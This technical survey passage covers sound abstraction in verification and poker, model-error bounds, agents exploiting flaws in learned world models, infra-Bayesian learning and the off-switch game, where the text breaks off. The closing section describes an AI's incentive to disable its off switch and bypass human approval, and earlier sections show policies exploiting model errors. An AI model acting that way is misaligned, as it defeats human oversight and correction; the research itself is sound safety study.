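Their method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, uses false alarms to improve the model. It starts with a coarse model built from conditions in the program's text, such as whether one variable is smaller than another. If a search of the model finds no violation, the program is correct. If the search finds one, the tool tries to follow the same path in the real program. It either succeeds, which means the bug is real, or gets stuck. When it gets stuck, it splits the group of states where this happened to remove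 the false path, then searches again. For the laser cutter, the tool gets stuck at the group containing 4 and 5. Splitting that group gives back the five-state model used to prove the machine safe.

Finding the smallest model that removes a given false alarm is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues settle for a split that is good enough and quick to find. They tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which two other tools of the same kind had failed to verify. After three refinements, it found a subtle error.

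Unlike in poker, a more detailed model can't give a worse guarantee here, because splitting a group under existential abstraction only removes runs from the model. A verifier can still prove anything it could prove before the split.

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out abstract interpretation, a general theory of sound approximation. An analyser runs the program on descriptions of values, such as ranges, instead of on the values themselves. If $x$ is a whole number from 0 to 10, then $x^2$ lies between 0 and 100, and subtracting $x$ gives something between $-10$ and 100. This range contains the true range of $x^2 - x$, which is 0 to 90, so the analyser can prove that the result never exceeds 100. But it raises a false alarm if a negative result would crash the program. In a loop, where a range might grow with every pass, the analyser jumps to a range so wide that further passes can't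 enlarge it. This loses precision but ensures that the analysis finishes. Some neural-network verifiers also compute with ranges.

### Systems with an opponent

The laser cutter's controller determines when the lid locks and the laser turns on, and everything else depends on the operator and the power supply. Proving safety means finding a strategy for the controller that keeps the cutter safe whatever the operator and power supply do. For that strategy to carry over from a model to the real system, the model must include everything the operator and power supply can really do, and it must not give the controller options it doesn't really have. The model can therefore forbid the controller to turn on the laser in the first minute, but it can't leave out the voltage dip.

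Alternating simulation, which dates from 1998, makes this precise. It again pairs model states with real states that look the same. For every pair $(m, r)$, it requires that

$$\forall a \;\; \exists a' \;\; \forall b' \;\; \exists b: \quad \bigl(\delta(m, a, b),\; \delta'(r, a', b')\bigr) \in R,$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ give the next state in the model and in the real system. For every move $a$ the player has in the model, there is a real move $a'$ such that for every real reply $b'$ by the opponent, the model contains a reply $b$ that leads to another matching pair.

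The formula also shows how to use the strategy. The player keeps a record of an imagined game in the model. On each turn, the player applies the strategy to the record to get a move $a$, then makes the corresponding real move $a'$. The opponent answers with $b'$, and the player enters the corresponding $b$ in the record. The record is always a legal play of the model in which the player has followed the winning strategy, so it never reaches a dangerous state. The real position always matches the record, so it is never dangerous either.

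Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2012), in *Counterexample-guided Planning*, extend this to games with payoffs and chance events. When they merge several of the player's states, they keep only the moves that lead to the same group from each of them. When they merge the opponent's states, they keep every move possible from any of them. The merged state's payoff is the lowest in the group, and the chance events stay as they are. They prove that if the player can guarantee an amount $p$ in the abstract game, the player can also guarantee it in the real one.

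The guarantee from an abstraction can be much weaker than what the player can achieve in the real game. In one example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the player can average 0.7 in the real game, but the opponent can hold the player to 0.15 in an abstraction of it. The remedy is again to refine the model. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) had already extended counterexample-guided refinement to games, where a counterexample is a whole strategy for the opponent instead of a single run. Chatterjee and colleagues check whether the opponent could carry out that strategy in the real game, and split the merged states if not.

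### What was unsound about the poker abstractions

The abstract games used by early poker programs broke the rule about the opponent. They removed bets and merged hands for both players. These restrictions are harmless on the program's own side, but on the opponent's side they make the game under-approximate the threat.

This diagnosis is an inference from comparing the two sets of definitions. Waugh and colleagues don't use the language of verification, although they trace one of their pathologies to a player who exploits the limits of the opponent's abstraction. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014) come closer to this diagnosis in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*. They describe abstracting another player's view as an assumption about how that player acts, and note that there is no worst-case guarantee if the opponent is abstracted. They explain that teams did it anyway because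 one computation produces the strategies for both seats when both players have the same abstraction.

The matching can fail when a program uses action translation. In the earlier example, the program treated a bet of 99 chips as a bet of 10 and called, which left 208 chips in the real pot but 30 in its record. These positions don't match because different amounts are at stake. Treating the bet as all-in would be no better, because the recorded pot would then be 2,010. The abstract game has no reply $b$ that corresponds to the real $b'$. Nested subgame solving, which Libratus used, adds the missing bet to the model after the opponent makes it.

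The same reasoning works for payoffs. Let $\Sigma_2$ be the opponent's real strategies and $\Sigma_2^M$ those in the model, and suppose that the model has the right payoffs. If the model includes every real strategy, then for any strategy $\sigma_1$ of the player,

$$\min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2^M} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\le\; \min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2),$$

because a minimum over a larger set can't be higher. The worst case in the model is then a floor under the real one. Waugh and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers the case where the two sets are equal, and Johanson and colleagues made that case practical for limit hold'em with CFR-BR. If the model leaves out some of the opponent's strategies, the inequality points the other way. The four-action program's loss of 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand was therefore the least that a best response could win from it, although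 it looked like the most.

This also helps explain why refinement was unpredictable in poker. Removing strategies from the program lowers the value of the abstract game, and removing strategies from its opponent raises it. When both are restricted, the abstract game's value can be higher or lower than the real game's, and refining the abstraction can move the abstract value in either direction.

The logical result concerns whether a run reaches a dangerous state, while the poker result concerns how much a player loses. A bet left out of the abstract game can cost the player anywhere from a fraction of a cent to the whole stack, depending on how the opponent uses it. For some decision problems, researchers can prove that a small error in the model causes only a small loss.

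Poker also differs in having hidden cards, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues' method applies only to games of perfect information, in which both players see everything and neither needs to randomise. A poker opponent is easy to over-approximate, for instance by letting them see the program's cards. Any guarantee against this opponent would also hold against a real one, who can do nothing the modelled one can't. But the guarantee would be very weak, since the program could never bluff successfully. The difficulty is finding a model that is sound and small without being too pessimistic to be useful.

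Under-approximations can still be used to find faults. If a restricted opponent can beat a strategy, a real opponent can too. Lisý and Bowling's local best response works this way. Ordinary software testing is similar. It tries only some of a program's runs, but any crash it finds is real.

### Secrets and averages

Some properties can be lost even when the abstraction is sound for safety. In software, a refinement is a more concrete version of a design that does only what the design allows. Programmers often refine a design by settling a choice it left open. The refined program's runs are a subset of the design's, so any property that can be checked one run at a time and holds for every run of the design still holds. Refinement can lose secrecy, because whether a program keeps a secret depends on how its runs compare with one another.

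In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe a system that can output any of 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Whatever the secret is, the possible outputs are 0 and 1, so the system satisfies the policy that possible outputs don't depend on secrets. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of this system, since it only does what the system could have done, but it reveals the secret.

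This is known as the refinement paradox. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan avoids it with a stricter refinement that also tracks the set of values the hidden variable could still have, given what an observer has seen. A refinement must not make that set smaller. The observer remembers earlier values, so a program that copies a secret into a visible variable and then overwrites that variable with zero still counts as revealing the secret.

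Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty. One of their examples is a one-second limit on the average response time over all runs. Suppose a design allows ten runs with one response each, nine taking 0.1 seconds and one taking 5. The average is 0.59 seconds. A refinement may keep only the slow run, which raises the average to 5 seconds.

Refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that still hold after any of the runs are removed. Clarkson and Schneider prove that these include every safety hyperproperty, meaning one whose violations can always be shown with a finite number of partial runs. One example requires a system to look deterministic to users without clearance. Two runs that start alike for such a user and then visibly differ are enough to violate it, and removing runs can't create such a pair. If a fixed number of runs is always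 enough to show a violation, a verifier can run that many copies of the program side by side and prove an ordinary safety property of the combination.

### A coin flip and a slow read

Probabilities can also change when an implementation replaces an abstraction. *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) studies programs in which several processes share data and a scheduler, in the worst case an adversary, decides which process runs next. Programmers usually design such a program as if each operation on the data happened instantly, then replace the operations with code that takes several steps. The standard test of that code is linearizability, which requires that instantaneous operations could have produced the results of every run in some order consistent with the actual timing.

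In one example, a shared variable starts at 1. A writer sets it to 2, flips a fair coin, and then sets it to 0 or 2 depending on the result. A reader reads the variable once, and the scheduler times the steps to make the value read as low as possible on average. If operations are instantaneous, the lowest possible average is 1. A read before the first write gives 1, and a read after the second gives 0 or 2 with equal chance. Waiting to see the coin doesn't help the scheduler, because the variable already holds 2 by then, so the reader gets 2 whenever the flip selects 2.

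Now replace the variable with three bits, $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The lowest-numbered bit that is set gives the value. To write a value, the code sets that bit and then clears the lower ones. To read, it scans upwards until it finds a set bit, then checks back down in case a lower one has been set in the meantime. This code is linearizable, but the scheduler can interrupt the read halfway:

| Event | $A_0$ | $A_1$ | $A_2$ |
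|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader scans up, finds $A_1$ set, and pauses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Writer writes 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If the coin gives 0: writer writes 0, reader checks $A_0$ and returns 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| If the coin gives 2: writer writes 2, reader checks $A_0$ and returns 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average is now 0.5 instead of 1. Each result is legitimate on its own, because an instantaneous read would return 0 after both writes and 1 before them. But the coin now determines whether the read counts as early or late, whereas whether an instantaneous read came before or after the first write would be settled before the coin was flipped. The scheduler doesn't need to see the coin, since it uses the same order of steps in both cases.

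No simulation relation connects this code to the instantaneous version. Just before the coin flip, the read in the instantaneous version must either have happened or not, and each choice is wrong for one result of the flip. Linearizability only requires that a matching run can be found afterwards, which preserves safety properties but not probabilities.

Golab and colleagues propose a stricter condition, strong linearizability, under which the order of operations is settled as the run unfolds and can't be revised later. They prove that under this condition, a scheduler that sees every coin flip immediately gains nothing from the replacement. Later work linked strong linearizability to simulation, which matches the implementation to the abstract program step by step. For finite runs, this matching preserves even hyperproperties, provided that the abstract program has them under every scheduler.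 (The system with the secret bit doesn't meet that requirement, because a scheduler could always choose to output the secret.) In *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found that step-by-step matching isn't enough when runs can be infinite and the property requires something good to happen eventually, and they added a condition that guarantees progress.

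Golab and colleagues consider a weaker scheduler, which can't intervene between a coin flip and the same process's next operation on shared data. They prove that no comparably general condition on the code stops this scheduler from gaining power, so a randomised program designed to withstand only the weaker scheduler is harder to repair than one designed for the stronger scheduler.

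## Models that are slightly wrong, and models that cannot be right

A sound over-approximation has to include everything the real system can do. A robot's kitchen has no source code from which to derive one, so engineers estimate a model from data, and its probabilities are always slightly off. A simulation relation either holds or fails, so it can't measure the effect of a small error, but another result can for decision problems without an opponent.

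### Small errors over many steps

A Markov decision process describes an agent acting in a world with chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$, here between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight of $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and its value is the average discounted total:

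$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Bigr].$$

No value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound, called the effective horizon, is also roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, it is 100.

Now suppose the agent has a model with slightly different rewards and transitions. In every state and for every action, the rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_T$ in L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Write $\hat V^\pi$ for the policy's value in the model. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in this value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

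$$\bigl|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\bigr| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof looks one step ahead. Let $D$ be the largest value error in any state. The immediate reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$. The model sends at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to the wrong next states, and each misplaced unit of probability costs at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the rest, the next state is right but its value may be wrong by up to $D$. Everything after the first step carries a factor of $\gamma$, so

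$$D \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma. Errors in the rewards grow in proportion to the horizon, but errors in the transitions grow with its square.

With a discount of 0.99, correct rewards and a transition error of 1 per cent, the lemma allows a value error of 49.5 out of a possible 100. Part of this is slack in the proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability at every step, even when the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. They obtain a bound that no one can improve:

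$$\bigl|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\bigr| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

The table applies both bounds to a transition error of 1 per cent.

| Discount | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

A simple case reaches the tight bound. Suppose the machine in the model runs forever and earns 1 per step, while the real machine has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of breaking down for good. The L1 distance is 1 per cent, because the model gives the working state 0.5 per cent too much probability and the broken state 0.5 per cent too little. With a discount of 0.99, the machine is worth 100 in the model and 66.9 in reality. An engineer who watched the real machine for 200 steps would see no breakdown 37 per cent of the time, so the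 error would be easy to miss.

These bounds apply to a fixed policy. If the agent computes the best policy in the model and uses it in the real world, it can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the value error, since the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best real one. Kroer and Sandholm's bound for abstract games contains a factor of 2 for the same reason.

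### What optimisation does to model error

The number $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in any state, but tests on recorded data measure the average error over the states in the recording. This difference matters more because the agent's choice of plan depends on the model's errors. The agent picks the plan that scores best in the model, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true value of 50, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. The agent will choose the plan with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 66.

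When decisions follow one another, the policy also determines which states the system visits. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average L1 error over the training data, and let $c_\pi$ be the largest ratio between how often policy $\pi$ meets a situation and how often the data contain it. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model, then for any other policy $\pi'$ the real costs $J$ satisfy

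$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2} \cdot \frac{\gamma\, C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the range of possible costs per step. A policy that spends 5 per cent of its time in a situation that makes up 0.05 per cent of the data has a $c$ of at least 100. Ross and Bagnell expect large values of $c_{\hat\pi}$ in practice. Where data are scarce the model may badly underestimate the cost, and optimisation then steers the policy there.

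The remedy is to keep collecting data. In each round, half of the new data come from running the current policy on the real system and half from a fixed exploration scheme, and the model is then refitted to all the data collected so far. This removes $c_{\hat\pi}$ from the bound. On a simulated helicopter, the method learned to hover under every exploration scheme tested, while fitting the model once to a single batch of data worked with only one scheme in each test. However, the method requires running policies on the real system that may perform badly.

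David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated the problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network on recordings of random play to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. Some early agents learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made a forming fireball vanish, which no movement can do in the real game. A "temperature" setting controlled how random the imitation was. The table gives the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of at most 2,100.

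| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, longer than either of the two agents with nearly perfect scores in the model. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so there was nothing to exploit. The model lacked the threat, just as the four-action poker game lacked some bets. At higher temperatures, the agent could rely less on any particular error. But finding that 1.15 was the best setting required tests in the real game, much as deciding when to stop a solver that was overfitting its abstract game required measurements in real poker.

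Far larger models have the same weakness. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, learned from 16.5 hours of recordings, to train a humanoid robot to lift a box. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the box in the model jump into its grasp. In another run, the hand stayed away from the box and the box slid towards it. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, where they failed, and retrained the model on recordings of those attempts. After seven such rounds and 4.4 more hours of data, the real robot lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts.

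How much an agent exploits its model's errors seems to depend heavily on how far ahead it plans. *WoVR* (2026) describes robot policies that learn to pursue successes that happen only in the model. It reduces the problem by starting imagined runs close to the decisive moments, so that errors have fewer steps to build up. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner that looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step earned nearly as much reward as its model predicted on the one task examined for exploitation, swinging up a two-link pendulum.

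*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It calls a model exploitable if some policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. When the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them exactly as reality does, or unless the choice of policy makes no difference in one of the two. The theorem counts even the tiniest reversal, so by itself it doesn't show that exploitation will be harmful. A second result limits the size. Let $\delta$ be half the largest L1 error. No two policies can be ranked in opposite ways by margins of more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and reality, as long as the effective horizon is at most

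$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a transition error of 1 per cent, $\delta$ is 0.005, and the formula rules out reversals larger than 1 only for horizons of about 15 steps or fewer. At a horizon of 100 steps, it rules out only reversals larger than 33, which is also Lobel and Parr's figure.

### Planning for the worst model

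A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with a set $U$ of them, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_{T \in U} V^\pi_T(s).$$

If the true transition function is in $U$, the result is a lower bound on the real value, for the same reason that a poker strategy computed against an unabstracted opponent has a reliable worst case. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) notes that such a process is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game in which the second player picks the transitions.

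An agent that plans for the worst member of $U$ loses reward whenever the real system is better than that member. Suppose the agent can run the machine from the earlier example or take a job with a certain reward of 0.7 per step. If $U$ contains every transition function within 1 per cent of the model, the machine's guaranteed value is 66.9 and the job's is 70, so a robust agent takes the job. If the machine would never have broken down, the agent loses 30 by choosing the job. A smaller $U$ would avoid this loss but might exclude the true transition function, in which case the machine's actual value could be lower than its guaranteed value.

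Methods that use learned models often penalise going where the model is uncertain, instead of computing a worst case. A harsher version treats every uncertain transition as a dead end. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises imagined runs that look hallucinated. On a simulated robot benchmark, its policies succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for an earlier method that also trained inside a world model and 48.7 per cent for the policy before this training. The best penalty for one group of tasks was more than three times as large as the best penalty for the other two groups.

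A penalty helps only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. Amigo and colleagues compared the spread of predictions from the smaller of their two robot models with its actual errors. The spread was only about a quarter of the error, and they describe the model as confidently wrong. A penalty based on that spread would probably have missed many of the mistakes.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, object that pessimism keeps agents from exploring and generalising, which are the reasons for having a model. They propose repairing the model by asking a judge which of two imagined runs is more physically realistic, focusing on the transitions where the model's predictions are least certain. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The judge in these experiments was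 a program that knew the true maze, so it is not yet clear how well human judgements would work.

### Learners without the truth

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also mention a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath it, which they attribute to a failure to model the trapped pedestrian. Making a model's probabilities more accurate doesn't help when the model leaves out the actual situation.

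For a learner that weighs several hypotheses, the assumption that one of them is true is called realizability. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates these probabilities as observations come in. Its prior contains a grain of truth if the true hypothesis has a prior probability $w$ greater than zero. The learner's overall prediction $\xi$ is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, so for every sequence of observations $x$, the probability $\xi(x)$ is at least $w$ times the true probability $\mu(x)$. It follows that

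$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[\mathrm{KL}_t\bigr] \le \ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$, the relative entropy, measures how far the learner's prediction at step $t$ is from the true probabilities and is zero when they agree. The total error over an unlimited future is finite, even for a very small $w$, so the predictions must eventually become accurate. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this idea to repeated games. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies and each plays a best response to those beliefs, the players learn to predict one another and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

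The guarantee covers only what the learner observes. An agent that wrongly believes a door leads to disaster will never open it, so it can learn to predict everything else perfectly and still hold that belief.

Without a grain of truth, even the guarantee about predictions fails. Suppose a valve fails on 8 per cent of days, independently, and an operator considers only two hypotheses, 1 per cent and 30 per cent, equally likely at the start. After 100 days with 8 failures, the odds are about 108 to 1 in favour of 1 per cent. After 1,000 days with 80 failures, they are more than $10^{20}$ to 1. Both hypotheses are false, but 1 per cent fits the data better in terms of relative entropy, so more data only make the operator more certain of it.

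Now suppose a failure costs 100, but the operator can avoid the damage by paying 3 a day for a standby valve. The operator expects to lose 1 a day without the standby, so doesn't pay, and loses 8 a day on average for as long as the valve is in use. If the prior had given the true rate even one chance in a million, it would typically have overtaken the 1 per cent hypothesis within about 140 days. (An AI system with a wrong prior about human preferences can become confidently wrong in the same way.)

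### Agents inside the world they model

The operator could fix the problem by adding more failure rates to the list. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that is part of the world it models has no such fix. The world contains the agent and much else, so the agent has too little memory to store a complete picture of it. A few physical laws might describe a large world briefly, but the agent would still have to work out their consequences, including its own next action, before taking that action.

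Self-reference can make a correct prediction impossible even with unlimited memory. If an agent predicts which of two buttons it will press and then presses the other, no definite prediction can be correct. A similar problem arises when two agents model each other, since each has to predict an agent that is predicting it.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard theoretical ideal of a learning agent, avoids these problems because it is modeled as separate from its environment. It considers every computable environment, but no computer can run AIXI, so an environment that contained AIXI would not be among them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that several failures often attributed to AIXI do occur, focusing on a variant that also predicts its own actions.

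Agents that model one another need a class of strategies that includes the best response to any reasonable belief about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", even about programs that consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a contradiction when a program asks whether it will press the left button with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program presses left with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed. The solution resembles the mixed equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

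With such an oracle, a Bayesian agent's best strategy is in the class of strategies it considers, so several equally powerful agents can each have a grain of truth about the others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

This shows that mutual prediction involves no logical contradiction, but it doesn't give a real agent a way to do it. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable: a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses when that has happened. An agent that must act by a deadline is still in a world that none of its hypotheses can fully describe.

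### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing on in 2020, addresses this by using less specific hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis gives exact probabilities for everything the agent might see, while an infra-Bayesian one gives a set of probability distributions without specifying which applies. For the valve, a hypothesis might be that the chance of failure is between 5 and 15 per cent each day and can change from day to day for any reason. This is true of the real valve, although it doesn't contain the number 8. A hypothesis can also describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict how objects move but can only narrow down what people will do.

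The agent values an action by its worst case. In Appel and Kosoy's notation, a model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations $o$, and the guaranteed reward is

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\bigl[r(a, o)\bigr].$$

With the range of 5 to 15 per cent, going without the standby valve could lose 15 a day, so the operator pays 3.

The agent starts with many models and has to learn which ones are true. A model is true if the real probabilities always stay within its sets, so several can be true at once. Over $T$ rounds, the regret of a learning algorithm against a true model is the shortfall from the best guaranteed reward:

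$$\mathrm{REG} = \max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \Bigl( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\Bigr] \Bigr).$$

The maximum covers every environment $\theta$ that stays within the model's sets, including one that reacts to the agent's past actions in ways that hurt it. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero, so the agent does about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees, or better.

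Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each model in a finite list has a bettor. If the model is true, its bettor makes money whenever the market's odds fall outside what the model allows. An extra bettor makes money when the odds are too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then keep winning, so the odds must come close to satisfying every true model. A second algorithm uses these odds to choose actions that either earn high rewards or help tell the remaining models apart.

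They prove a regret bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$ over $T$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, for robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt[3]{T}$. After a million episodes, it has shrunk by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100. For robust linear bandits, a simpler kind of repeated choice, they reduced the dependence on the number of dimensions from quadratic to linear.

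These bounds still assume that at least one model on the list is true. This assumption is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, since a wide enough set will contain almost anything, but wide sets guarantee little. An operator whose two hypotheses were "0 to 2 per cent" and "20 to 40 per cent" would again have no guarantee. Appel and Kosoy also state that their algorithm for decision processes is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$.

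In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected to all decision rules based only on the worst case, because a person who followed one could never cross a street. Infra-Bayesians can reply that the person's model need not include drivers who swerve at pedestrians. But then the behaviour depends on which possibilities the designer includes, much as a Bayesian's depends on the prior.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and measured how much reward it gave up by being cautious. The agent chose repeatedly between two options. In "risky" worlds, the option that usually gave more reward occasionally lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent worked without a probability of being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents used one that was sometimes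 badly wrong. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent that always took the option with the higher expected reward.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

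The Bayesian agent in the third row had a grain of truth, since it gave risky worlds a 1 per cent probability. It would have learned eventually, but only after the damage was done. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The experiment is very small, with two options and no lasting states, and Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

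Appel and Kosoy's bounds don't cover harm that can happen only once. In their framework, each action has the same set of possibilities in every round, and a decision process restarts with each episode. A mistake can therefore ruin one round or one episode, but it can't take away rewards that the model guarantees later. The operator with the valve gets a new day after every failure, but an agent that could destroy the plant would need a guarantee about its first attempt.

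## Game-theoretic safety results when players differ from the model

A person who can turn off an AI system before it acts is one protection against a ruinous first attempt. This works only if the system leaves the off switch alone, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason to disable the switch, since being turned off would keep it from reaching that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that under certain conditions an AI system does better by its own standards if it keeps the switch working. The theorem is correct, and much of the later work on it examines what happens when the human or the AI differs from the players in the game.

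### The off-switch game

An AI system is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, where $U$ may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch. The AI's goal is the human's utility, so both players receive the same payoff:

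| The AI's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows $U$, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when $U$ is at least zero, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$ to the AI. Its incentive to wait is the difference between this and its best alternative:

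$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0) \ge 0.$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. If the AI assigns some probability to $U$ being positive and some to $U$ being negative, $\Delta$ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best choice. This is Theorem 1 of the paper.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that Alice wants the booking and puts its value between −10 and 90, asking is only slightly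 better than booking at once, at 40.5 against 40.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, because she misjudges the hotel or Rob mishears her. With the more confident belief, asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\epsilon) \times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\epsilon,$$

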